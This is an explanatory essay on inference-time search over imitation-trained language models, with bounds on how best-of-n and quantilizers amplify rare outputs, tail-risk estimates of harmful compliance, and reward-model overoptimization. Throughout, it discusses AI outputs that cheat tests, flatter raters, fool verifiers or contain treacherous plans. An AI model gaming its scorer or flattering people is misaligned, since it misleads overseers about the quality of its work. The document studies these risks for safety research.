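# Search at inference time over imitation-trained models, and what it does to their values

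## Imitation-trained models and search at inference time

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train one on a very large body of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it assigns high probability to the words people wrote. They can then improve its answers by training it further, which changes the weights, or by using extra computation at inference, when the model is in use. In the second approach, the weights stay fixed while the model writes many answers, or many beginnings of answers, and a separate procedure selects which to keep. Researchers call this inference-time search or test-time scaling, and *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) defines it as extra computation that improves outputs "without modifying the model weights".

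Search of this kind can make a model considerably more capable, but its effect on the model's values is less clear. A model trained to imitate people behaves like them in many ways, and researchers disagree about how much of that similarity remains when a search selects among the model's answers.

### Learning by imitation

An *imitative model* learns to predict or reproduce human behaviour, such as writing or playing chess. From a database of human chess games, it can learn how likely a person is to make each legal move in any position. Training works the same way for writing and chess. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or move. The training procedure then computes a penalty, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty.

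This penalty explains why the output is a distribution and not a single best guess. Suppose seven people in ten finish a certain sentence with "tea" and the other three with "coffee". A model that put all its probability on "tea" would incur an infinite penalty at the first "coffee"; the lowest average penalty comes from probabilities of 70% and 30%. To produce text, the program draws a word at random according to such probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product over its words:

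π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The *prior* is this distribution over whole answers to a given prompt, before any search. Two draws from it will usually differ. Almost every string of words has a nonzero probability under the prior, though for most strings it is extremely small.

A *disposition* is how likely a model is to behave in a given way across situations, such as flattering or deceiving. Experimenters measure a model's "values" as dispositions, which they estimate by counting how many outputs have some *trait*, such as an unearned compliment. An imitative model learns both good and bad dispositions from the people in its data.

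An imitation-trained model also picks up its demonstrators' level of skill. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on agents that learn by watching an expert, describes a performance "ceiling" set by the quality of the demonstrations, so that even perfect imitation of a mediocre player yields a mediocre player. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) sets out three ways in which an imitative model can outdo its sources. First, if many people know how to do something but make different mistakes, taking the most common choice at each point may give a better result than any one person's full performance. Sampling at low temperature, a setting that favours likelier words, makes the model do this. Second, if the sources are specialists who mostly keep to their own subjects, the model can answer as the right specialist on each. Third, if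 the data show often enough how pieces of knowledge combine, the model may combine pieces that no single source held together. The first way fails when everyone makes the same mistake, and the framework does not cover the discovery of skills that nobody in the data had. The experiments also used a controlled, artificial setting. Imitation alone seems to tend to stop near the level of the demonstrators, with some room above it.

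### What the search steers by

A search needs a *scorer*, which is anything that can tell better outputs from worse ones. Some scorers are much more trustworthy than others. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the data used to train reasoning models by what does the checking, and scorers for search can be sorted the same way. Sometimes a program can check an output by comparing a number with the known answer, running a test suite on code, or passing a proof through a proof checker such as Lean. Sometimes the result can be checked in the environment, such as whether an agent has changed a setting in a web application. There is often no such test for medical advice, factual accuracy or safety, so a person or a model has to judge.

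The judge may be a person, as when OpenAI used human judgement to choose the best of a few attempts for some of the proofs in its *First Proof submissions*. More often it is a *reward model*, a model trained on human or AI judgements to predict how good an output is. The word "verifier" can mislead because it covers both programs that establish correctness and learned models that only estimate it. Li and colleagues note that even rule-based checkers can reject correct answers in an unexpected form, while superficial cues can sway a model acting as judge.

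*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the true reward r\*, meaning how good an answer really is, from r̂, the estimate available to the search. The search maximizes r̂. Whether this also increases r\* depends on where the two differ, and errors among rare outputs do particular damage because strong selection searches among those outputs.

Some scorers rate only finished outputs, while a *process verifier* rates unfinished ones so it can guide the search at every step.

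### Three kinds of search

A model that has learned arithmetic from schoolchildren's exercise books might, when asked four times for 468 + 357, write 815, 725, 825 and 815. It sometimes fails to carry because the children did. The scorer subtracts 357 from each answer and awards a point if the result is 468.

*Best-of-n* draws n outputs from the prior and returns the one the scorer rates highest. Here n is 4 and the search returns 825. Without a scorer, one might take a majority vote, which would return 815 because two of the four runs dropped the same carry. Voting works when right answers agree with one another more than wrong ones do. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, combine the two ideas with a learned verifier that processes all the candidates together before rating each one. When choosing among 64 answers, it improved accuracy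 on hard mathematics problems by up to 6% over strong alternatives.

*Step-by-step guided decoding* uses the scorer earlier, on unfinished attempts. The model works from right to left, as the children do, and all its attempts begin with a 5 in the units column. In the tens column, some continue with 1 and others with 2. A process verifier rates "25" above "15", and the search drops "15" before finishing it. In the hundreds column, it drops the 7 and keeps the 8. Beam search, the best-known version, keeps a fixed number of the highest-rated beginnings at each step. On a real problem, a step would be a line of reasoning, and there might be hundreds of steps, with the scorer used at each one.

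*Tree search* treats each beginning as a branch and extends the promising ones, but it can also return to a neglected branch if the leading one does poorly. Monte Carlo tree search, one version of this method, judges a branch partly by the results further along it. If the verifier could not distinguish "15" from "25", the search might complete each several times, find that no completion of "15" passes the check, and then work only on "25". According to *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), beam search and tree search typically depend on a verifier or a process reward model for guidance.

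A model can also use extra computation to revise its answer repeatedly. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes an experiment in which revision helped more on easy problems and search with a verifier helped more on hard ones, defined as those the model seldom solved on its first attempt.

### How far the output has moved

To ask whether a search has preserved a model's behaviour, one needs a measure of change. The usual one is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). Write p(y) for an output's probability under the prior and s(y) for its probability after the search. Then

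KL = Σ s(y) · ln( s(y) / p(y) )

where the sum runs over all outputs. The fraction s(y)/p(y) is the *probability ratio*, so the KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio over the outputs that the search returns. It is zero when the search changes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*; one nat corresponds to outputs that are, on a logarithmic average, e ≈ 2.72 times as probable as before.

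Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of its answers without search and in 50% with it. If we count only whether an answer flatters, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.80 − 0.29, which is about 0.51 nats.

Because the divergence is an average, it can be small even when the probability of a rare act has changed a great deal. If a search makes a dangerous act a thousand times as likely, raising it from one answer in a million to one in a thousand, the divergence over the two outcomes is only about 0.006 nats. A low figure is therefore poor evidence about catastrophes, though it is good evidence that typical behaviour has changed little.

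### Search in use

Developers already sell search as a product. OpenAI's developer documentation for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 describes a "pro" mode that does more model work on difficult tasks at a higher cost. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6, the user receives a single final answer, but this description doesn't specify whether a scorer picks one candidate or the model merges several. Google attributes the results of Gemini 3 Deep Think to parallel reasoning that explores several hypotheses at once.

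All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes a coding agent that attempted each software repair several times. The company discarded the patches that failed tests and had a critic model choose among the rest. The underlying agent model stayed the same, but the success rate rose from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five. A better scorer may allow larger gains. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solved 88.0% of the tasks on a reverse-engineering benchmark in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The second figure counts a task as solved if any of the four attempts succeeded, so it is what best-of-4 would achieve with a perfect scorer.

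In the most extreme cases, the model fills nearly every role in the search. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra run up to 64 agents at once on a problem in graph theory. Some agents developed rival approaches in isolation, others looked for flaws in each candidate proof, and a root agent launched new rounds. The prompt required at least eight hours of work before the model could consider giving up, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the proof took just under an hour.

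None of these models is purely imitative. After learning to predict text, they go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scorer grades them, and the training procedure changes the weights to make high-graded outputs more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason this way, and Li and colleagues find reinforcement methods recurring across the published recipes for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K1.5, Qwen3 and others. Such training can put a kind of search inside the model. *o1 a technical primer* describes OpenAI's first reasoning model as having learned through reinforcement to try out and discard ideas within one long chain of thought, without an explicit search algorithm. A system can also combine reinforcement learning with parallel thinking, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) credits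 that system to both.

Most experiments on search start from models with this mixture. The *base policy* is the model from which a search draws its samples. Huang and colleagues describe it as a language model trained "in some manner", and they include reinforcement learning from human feedback among their examples. Measurements on such a model show how far search departs from a partly imitative starting point, but they provide less evidence of how human that starting point was.

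### Two senses of "intact", and two views

Best-of-n and tree search do not update a model's weights, so they leave the behaviour of any single sample unchanged. In that sense, the claim that search leaves a model's values intact is true by construction. The claim can also mean that the whole system of model, scorer and search behaves as the model alone would. That is an empirical claim, and it can be false. In the arithmetic example, the model is right one time in four, while the system is right whenever at least one of its four samples is.

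OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as "the same underlying model" with parallel computation at inference, and generally treats the plain model's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risk. A forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, had objected to the lack of a system card for the earlier GPT-5.4 Pro, on the grounds that a model with parallel computation is meaningfully more capable in the areas that matter for catastrophe. That objection concerns capability, but the same reasoning applies to dispositions, which a test of single samples would also miss.

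Those who expect human-like dispositions to survive can argue that this kind of search only selects from what the imitative model produces. Best-of-n sampling can make any given output at most n times as likely. If the model writes a treacherous plan once in a billion answers, the best of a hundred samples will be such a plan at most once in ten million. The search also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model can't learn to please or deceive the scorer. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, and might install dispositions that no human ever had. On this argument, a developer who wants superhuman skill together with human values would do better to get the skill from search than from reinforcement learning.

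The opposing argument starts from the fact that search returns outputs unlike the model's usual ones, while a model's decency, like a person's, shows mainly in what it usually does. The scorer rewards some kind of success, such as passing tests or winning a reader's approval, and an unusual share of the highest-scoring outputs may have succeeded by cheating the test or flattering the reader. Even if such outputs are one in a billion, a search that examines a billion candidates may find one. Guiding the search at every step can require fewer candidates, since a few hundred slightly unusual choices can add up to a text that the model would practically never have written unaided. Training data are thin for outputs that the prior makes very improbable, so there may be little reason to expect them to resemble anything a person would do.

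The two sides can agree on all the mechanics of search. Much of their disagreement is about how strongly practical searches select, and how closely high scores correlate with bad traits among the candidates a model actually produces. It is harder to decide how to interpret a model's improbable outputs, because they may only be failures of imitation, whereas even a person's rarest acts are their own.

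## How far best-of-n can move a model's output

Best-of-n is simple enough that we can calculate how strongly it selects. It can make any given output at most n times as likely, whatever scorer is used, even a malicious one.

### The distribution after selection

For a single prompt, suppose that the scorer never gives two outputs the same score. As before, p(y) is an output's probability under the prior and s(y) is its probability after the search. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the prior scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then F(y) − F⁻(y) is p(y), the probability that the draw is y itself.

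The best of n draws scores no higher than y exactly when all n of them do. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability F(y)ⁿ. By the same reasoning, the best draw scores lower than y with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. Subtracting leaves the probability that the best draw is y:

s(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove this formula. A difference of two nth powers factorizes, which gives

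s(y) = p(y) · [ F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ + F(y)ⁿ⁻² F⁻(y) + … + F⁻(y)ⁿ⁻¹ ]

The bracket contains n terms, each at most 1 because it is a product of probabilities. Therefore s(y) ≤ n · p(y), so best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the original model.

There is a shorter argument for the same ceiling, and it covers more cases. A search can return only what it has drawn. The chance that at least one of n draws is y equals 1 − (1 − p(y))ⁿ, which is never more than n · p(y). Nothing in this depends on how the choice among the draws is made, and y can just as well stand for a whole class of outputs, such as all those that flatter the user. So the ceiling still holds if scores tie or a person does the choosing. It also holds for "soft" best-of-n, which picks among its samples at random with odds that rise exponentially with the score. (According to *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized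 Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026), the soft version with finitely many samples always stays closer to the prior, in KL divergence, than it would with unlimited samples.)

Only the highest-scoring outputs come near the ceiling. When each output has a tiny probability, the bracket is close to n · uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of the prior that scores lower than y. For n = 16, only outputs above about the 83rd percentile become more likely. An output at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, one at the 90th about 3 times as likely, and one at the median about 1/2,000 as likely.

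A pass-or-fail scorer can keep the probability ratio far below n, because it gives all passing outputs the same score. If a share w of the prior passes, best-of-n makes each passing output (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w times as likely, which can't exceed 1/w however large n grows. The schoolchildren's arithmetic model was right one time in four, so its ratio can't exceed 4. With four samples it returns the right answer 68% of the time, and with a million, practically always.

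### The KL divergence

The same approximation gives the KL divergence. Under the prior, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The divergence is the average, over the outputs the search returns, of the logarithm of n · uⁿ⁻¹, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. For the best of n draws, the average of ln u is −1/n. Hence

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | Highest possible probability ratio | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Share of the prior that becomes likelier | Win rate against a single draw, at most |
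|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 1.8 | 17% | 94.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 0.0014% | 99.9999% |

The win rate is how often the returned output scores higher than one fresh draw from the prior, with a tie counting as half a win. Beirami and colleagues prove that it can't exceed n/(n + 1). The search's n draws and the fresh one make n + 1 in total, and each is equally likely to be the best.

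Increasing the number of samples from a thousand to a million adds only 6.9 nats of KL divergence, so by this measure best-of-n drifts slowly. For rare disasters, the measure that matters is how many times more likely best-of-n can make an output than the original model does, and that maximum grows a thousandfold over the same range.

Many papers had treated the formula for the divergence as exact, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound, and sometimes a very loose one. If a model has two equally likely outputs, heads and tails, and the scorer prefers heads, then with enough samples the search returns heads nearly every time. The divergence approaches ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the likeliest output is well below 1. Long free text usually meets that condition, but the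 answer to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" does not. For that question, the formula already overestimated the divergence at around 20 samples from a Gemma model.

In another of their examples, a model has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of one in ten thousand, and the other four are equally likely. The divergence levels off near 1.4 nats after a few dozen samples and stays close to that when n is in the hundreds. As n passes ten thousand, it climbs towards 9.2 nats because the search has begun to find the best output. Someone who measured the divergence at n = 100 would wrongly conclude that more sampling changes nothing.

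### Rare harmful outputs

Suppose that harmful outputs of some kind have a total probability p under the prior. Best-of-n then returns one with probability at most np.

| n | p = one in a billion | p = one in ten thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | at most 1 in 62.5 million | at most 0.16% |
| 1,000 | at most 1 in a million | at most 10% |
| 1,000,000 | at most 0.1% | no limit |

The bound np is useless once n reaches 1/p, because it then equals 1. With that many samples, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is harmful, and whether the search returns it depends entirely on the scorer. If harmful outputs score no better or worse than the rest, the search returns them at their original rate, p. The rate gets close to np only if they outscore nearly everything else.

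For a deployed system, the bound stops being reassuring at a smaller n, because the risk also grows with the number of queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produce about one harmful output daily. Best-of-16 could raise that to sixteen. At a billion queries a day, a harm with a one-in-a-billion chance per query could occur a thousand times a day under best-of-1,000. That rate might be tolerable for insults but would not be for working instructions to make a pathogen.

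An experiment by Angell and colleagues shows how large p can be in practice. They put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five fairly small models that their developers had trained to refuse. They collected 10,000 answers per request and had another model judge them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave just one answer, always choosing the likeliest next word, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples, it did so at least once for 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A search over those 10,000 samples with a scorer that favoured harm would have succeeded on every request that had received at least one harmful answer. The models' ranking also changed with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B over few samples, but less safe beyond about a thousand.

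Some of these cases may be the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests when a harmless model is sampled 10,000 times per request. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge wrongly flags at most about one answer in 50,000, though its error rate could differ between models.

Testing for small p takes many samples. If N samples contain no harmful output, a tester can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/N. Ten thousand clean samples therefore leave room for a harm rate of about 30% under best-of-1,000. Lowering that ceiling to 1% with clean samples alone would take about 300 times as many samples as the search will use. Angell and colleagues found a way to use fewer samples for moderately rare harms. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, sampled from the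 altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely it was under the original model relative to the altered one. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand from 500 samples. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict the probability for another.

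Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across queries instead. The highest probability of bad behaviour in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. They use this to forecast risks, including power-seeking actions, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

Whether p is low enough also depends on how hard the task is, because harder tasks need a larger n. If successful outputs have prior probability g, a search needs about 1/g samples to find one, and the ceiling on harm becomes p/g. This is low only if harmful outputs are much rarer than successful ones. If a model finds a certain proof once in a million attempts and writes something treacherous once in a billion, a search for the proof has at most a 0.1% risk of returning something treacherous. If the model writes something treacherous once in ten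 thousand attempts, p/g is greater than 1 and the bound offers no protection.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed capping the probability ratio as a design principle. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal, which Taylor presented in 2016. Taylor was worried about agents that maximize an incomplete goal, such as making money on the stock market regardless of whether they cause a crash. A *quantilizer* instead picks at random from the top fraction q of some base distribution of actions, ranked by how well they serve the goal. The base distribution might be the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. An imitative model's prior is a distribution of this kind.

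Let D(a) be the base probability of an action a. The quantilizer gives each action in the top fraction q the probability D(a)/q and every other action zero (with an adjustment for an action that straddles the boundary), so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Let c(a) be any harm that the stated goal omits, provided that it is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of its probabilities times c(a). Since each of those probabilities is at most D(a)/q, the sum is at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. On average, a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times as harmful as plain imitation, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times.

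Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest expected score of any strategy with this guarantee, which is that the expected cost never exceeds 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the cost function. A strategy that gave some action more than 1/q times its base probability would break the guarantee, because the whole cost might fall on that action. The guarantee therefore amounts to capping each action's probability at 1/q times its base probability. To maximize the expected score under that cap, we raise the best action to its limit, then the next best, and so on until the probability is used up, which is quantilization. A commenter on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the work, because it means that someone who can name a safe policy, and knows nothing about the cost except that it isn't negative, might as well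 quantilize.

The theorem also explains why quantilizers don't sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or simply take the action at the 99th, which a reader asked about in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*. Always taking one fixed action raises its probability to 1, and if the action was rare, the ratio of its new probability to its original one is enormous. Sampling from the 90th to the 99th percentile raises the ceiling on that ratio from 10 to 11 and lowers the score, so it is worth doing only if there is reason to think that the disasters are concentrated in the top 1%.

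Best-of-n is a rough quantilizer with q = 1/n. Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer can each make an output at most ten times as likely as it was under the original model, so they share the same cost bound. The quantilizer always returns something from the top tenth, whereas best-of-10 does so 65% of the time. Against a single draw from the model, best-of-10 wins at most 91% of the time and the quantilizer 95%, but best-of-10 diverges less from the model, by 1.4 nats rather than 2.3. Best-of-26 matches the quantilizer's 2.3 nats and wins 96% of the time, but it can make an output up to 26 times as likely. Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n does better on divergence than drawing until an output passes a threshold, a procedure with the same mathematical form as a quantilizer. The quantilizer still seems the better choice against rare disasters, because at the same divergence it can't raise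 the probability of any output as much.

A searcher can also draw more samples without raising the limit on how much more likely any output can become. Picking at random from the best 10,000 of a million draws makes no output more than a hundred times as likely as in a single draw. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, pursue a related aim with a version of best-of-n that penalizes candidates too unlikely under the prior, and they prove that its performance doesn't decay as n grows. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses a similar limit to reduce copyright risk, restricting how far the probability of any text can rise above its probability under a safe model.

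### Objections to quantilizers

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution, or ten times when q is 0.1. This guarantee offers little protection if the base distribution already does great harm. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. If people's actions do great harm and great good in roughly equal measure, selecting for a narrower goal could multiply the harm by 1/q and lose the good.

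Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, models performance as the stated reward plus a hidden reward that the designer left out. Quantilizers give the best guarantee if the hidden reward has an upper limit. If it has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee. If it has only a lower limit, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or outright optimization.

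Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games whose stated rewards could be exploited. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers, which were networks trained on the top fraction q of human demonstrations, did better than the reinforcement learners in all three games. Compared with networks that imitated all the demonstrations, they did substantially better in the hopping game, at q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two. The guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game. With training errors added, the theory was little help in predicting which game would go well.

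On harder tasks, a participant in the discussion of cutting off the upper end observes that people don't ordinarily cure cancer, so a system can't do it and also keep to likely actions. By the same p/g calculation, if human attempts succeed once in a billion, q has to be about a billionth, which loosens the cost bound by a factor of about a billion. One might quantilize many small steps instead, but the ratios multiply from step to step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, with an efficient algorithm, by making an assumption about how costs at different steps are related.

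A more radical objection is that a quantilizer does no better than a perfect optimizer that can output only a few bits. In a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies drawn from the base distribution, about a fraction q belong to the top q. The first of these usually appears within a few multiples of 1/q places, so specifying its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits. An optimizer allowed that many bits can do as well as the quantilizer. That is about 10 bits for q = 1/1,000, 20 for a millionth and 30 for a billionth. Researchers had already considered controlling a superintelligence by restricting its output channel and were mostly dissatisfied with the idea, so on this view quantilizers add nothing.

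The equivalence holds for the score, but whether it extends to danger depends on what the bits select from. If twenty bits give a position on a list of the imitative model's outputs, they select one of about a million, which is best-of-1,000,000. An output with a prior probability of one in a billion appears on such a list only one time in a thousand. Bits that spell out a strategy directly, as computer code does, are not restricted in this way and might describe something that no person would ever do. The objection assumes a base distribution over strategies in general, where anything that takes b bits to describe has a probability of about 2⁻ᵇ, and it seems right there. If the base distribution is human behaviour, the objection shows only that a quantilizer with a tiny q selects powerfully among human-like options. In practice, a superintelligent optimizer behind a 20-bit channel might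 also look for a way around it, whereas best-of-n selects with a short loop that compares scores.

### Selection compared with changing the weights

Developers can also get high scores with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, Buck (2022) doubted that reinforcement learning from human feedback is worse than filtering a model's outputs, and other researchers disputed this in the comments.

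One of them, davidad, argued that human raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive fabrication to "I don't know", but that human writing that looks well reasoned is more likely to be well reasoned. In this argument, a model trained on human writing reproduces that correlation, and filtering selects from outputs in which it still holds. Reinforcement learning can break the correlation by teaching the model to produce the appearance of good reasoning directly.

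Erik Jenner gave a toy version with two correlated Gaussian variables, X and Y. Suppose X is the score and Y is the quality we care about, both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.5. If we draw 1,000 pairs and keep the one with the highest X, its X will average 3.24 and its Y 1.62, because we also keep the Y that was drawn with that X. If we instead change the parameters by raising only the mean of X to 3.24, a single draw will score as high on average, but the average Y will still be 0.

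Buck's reply to davidad relied on a penalty that developers commonly add to the training. The model then maximizes the score r minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, and the ideal solution is the prior reweighted:

s(y) ∝ p(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

In Jenner's example, this formula raises Y by 0.5 for every unit increase in X, exactly as selection does. The penalty also discourages the bad solution of raising X alone. Moving only X to 3.24 produces a divergence of 7.0 nats, compared with 5.2 if Y moves with it and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Jenner had not had this result in mind, and became much less sure of the case against reinforcement learning. The remaining argument applies to training that falls short of the ideal. Sam Marks and two colleagues described a model that blends three components, whose outputs are true and persuasive, only true, and only persuasive. Training for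 persuasiveness alone may shift all the weight to the third component, whereas filtering the original model's outputs for persuasiveness also makes them truer. Marks did not find the example very convincing, partly because it requires a model too rigid to represent the reweighted distribution.

A commenter called LawrenceC pointed out a weakness that even ideal training has. Suppose there are a million normal sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence that the scorer mistakenly gives 100,000. A 0.01-quantilizer, which picks at random from the top 1% of sentences, chooses the adversarial one only about one time in ten thousand, because it can't multiply any sentence's probability by more than 100. The exponential formula has no such limit. To keep the adversarial sentence from taking more than half of the probability, β must be above about 7,200. At that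 setting, the probability of the best normal sentence rises only 1.4% relative to that of the worst, so the training achieves almost nothing. Best-of-n and quantilizers use only the order of the scores, so the size of a single error doesn't affect them, though frequent errors near the top of the ranking can.

Selection needs more computation than training to provide this protection. If scores follow a bell curve, reaching six standard deviations above the mean takes about a billion samples, while a trained model might get there in one. Jenner suspected that selection seems safer only because nobody selects hard enough to please raters as much as a trained model does. Rohin Shah expected the problem at the extremes to be worse with selection than with training, because selection can raise the score only by sampling more and more extreme outputs, while training can change how the model produces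 them.

LawrenceC put the difference in distance at 30 nats or more. Reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences that improbable under the original model, but nobody will ever draw e³⁰ samples, about ten trillion, and pick the best. (Any long text is this improbable, so the comparison makes more sense if the 30 nats are the logarithm of a probability ratio.) LawrenceC added that best-of-e³⁰ is still "not clearly safe either". Among ten trillion samples, a treacherous plan with a prior probability of one in a billion would appear about ten thousand times.

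## How selection raises competence, and when it stops

Search is useful because drawing many samples makes a rare good answer more likely to appear, just as it does a rare harmful one. A good answer with prior probability p appears among n samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and best-of-n returns it if the scorer rates it above the rest. A model that proves a lemma once in a hundred attempts will prove it 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99.996% of the time with 1,000. As a rule of thumb, 3/p samples give a 95% chance of success.

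### Coverage

The number of samples a search needs depends on *coverage*, the probability that the prior gives to good outputs. Two models with the same benchmark average can differ in coverage on individual problems. Suppose each solves 10% of a benchmark in one attempt. The first has a 10% chance on every problem, so with 100 samples and a perfect checker it solves practically all of them. The second always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, so more samples don't help. Most models fall somewhere in between. If success probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the problems would remain unsolved after n attempts, so each tenfold increase in samples would remove about nine-tenths of the remaining failures.

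Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, grows with repeated sampling and automatic checking. A DeepSeek coding model solved 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each, and 56% with 250. Pythia-160M, a tiny and very weak model, gained even more on a set of competition mathematics problems. It answered 0.27% correctly in one attempt and 57% within 10,000. Some of those successes were probably lucky guesses, since the checker compared only final answers. On competitive programming problems, where a guess is unlikely to succeed, no Pythia model produced a correct program in 10,000 attempts per problem.

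OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra on reverse engineering also suggest that some tasks are much harder for the model than others. Its success rate was 88.0% per attempt. If all the tasks were equally hard, four independent attempts would leave about 0.02% of them unsolved, but 0.8% remained unsolved.

Coverage is seldom exactly zero, but it can be too low for sampling to find a correct answer in practice, and it falls quickly as tasks get longer. If a proof needs twenty steps and the model gets each one right half the time, about one attempt in a million produces a complete proof. If the model gets each step right one time in ten, that drops to one in 10²⁰. Best-of-n therefore makes a model reliable at things it can already do occasionally. For an imitative model, these may include things that no demonstrator did reliably, but not answers that the model practically never produces.

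### Wrong answers that pass

Even a pass-or-fail checker can limit the search if it sometimes passes wrong answers. If a share g of the model's answers are right and pass, and a share f are wrong but pass anyway, then a passing answer is right with probability g/(g + f), however many samples the search draws. For example, a test suite might pass one wrong patch in every 1,000 attempts. If the model repairs the bug in 10% of attempts, 99% of the passing patches are correct, but if it repairs the bug once in 10,000 attempts, only 9% are. A small rate of false passes therefore does the most damage on hard problems, which are the ones that call for a search.

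Learned scorers grade answers instead of passing or failing them. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, point out that best-of-n then succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. More samples raise both scores, so they don't guarantee success. On one multiple-choice mathematics problem, a small Qwen model was right in 30% of single attempts, and best-of-n with a reward model stayed below 80% however many samples it used. On about 175 of 500 such problems, best-of-64 had between a 10% and 90% chance of being right, so the result still depended heavily on chance.

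### The rise and fall

With a learned scorer, drawing more samples can also make the results worse. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a model trained to judge whether a worked solution is correct. Selecting solutions with this verifier improved accuracy up to about 400 samples, after which accuracy began to fall. The paper attributes the decline to solutions that fool the verifier, which a longer search is more likely to find. This is *overoptimization*, in which the score keeps rising under stronger selection while true quality falls.

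Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted a formula to the curve. Collecting human judgements on thousands of samples per prompt would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model stand in for the truth, trained smaller ones on its preferences and used those to select. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the prior, the gain in true score under best-of-n followed

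R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

where α and β are constants for each scorer. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the decline is slow when measured in samples. If quality peaks at 100 samples, the formula implies that the search would need about five million to lose the whole gain.

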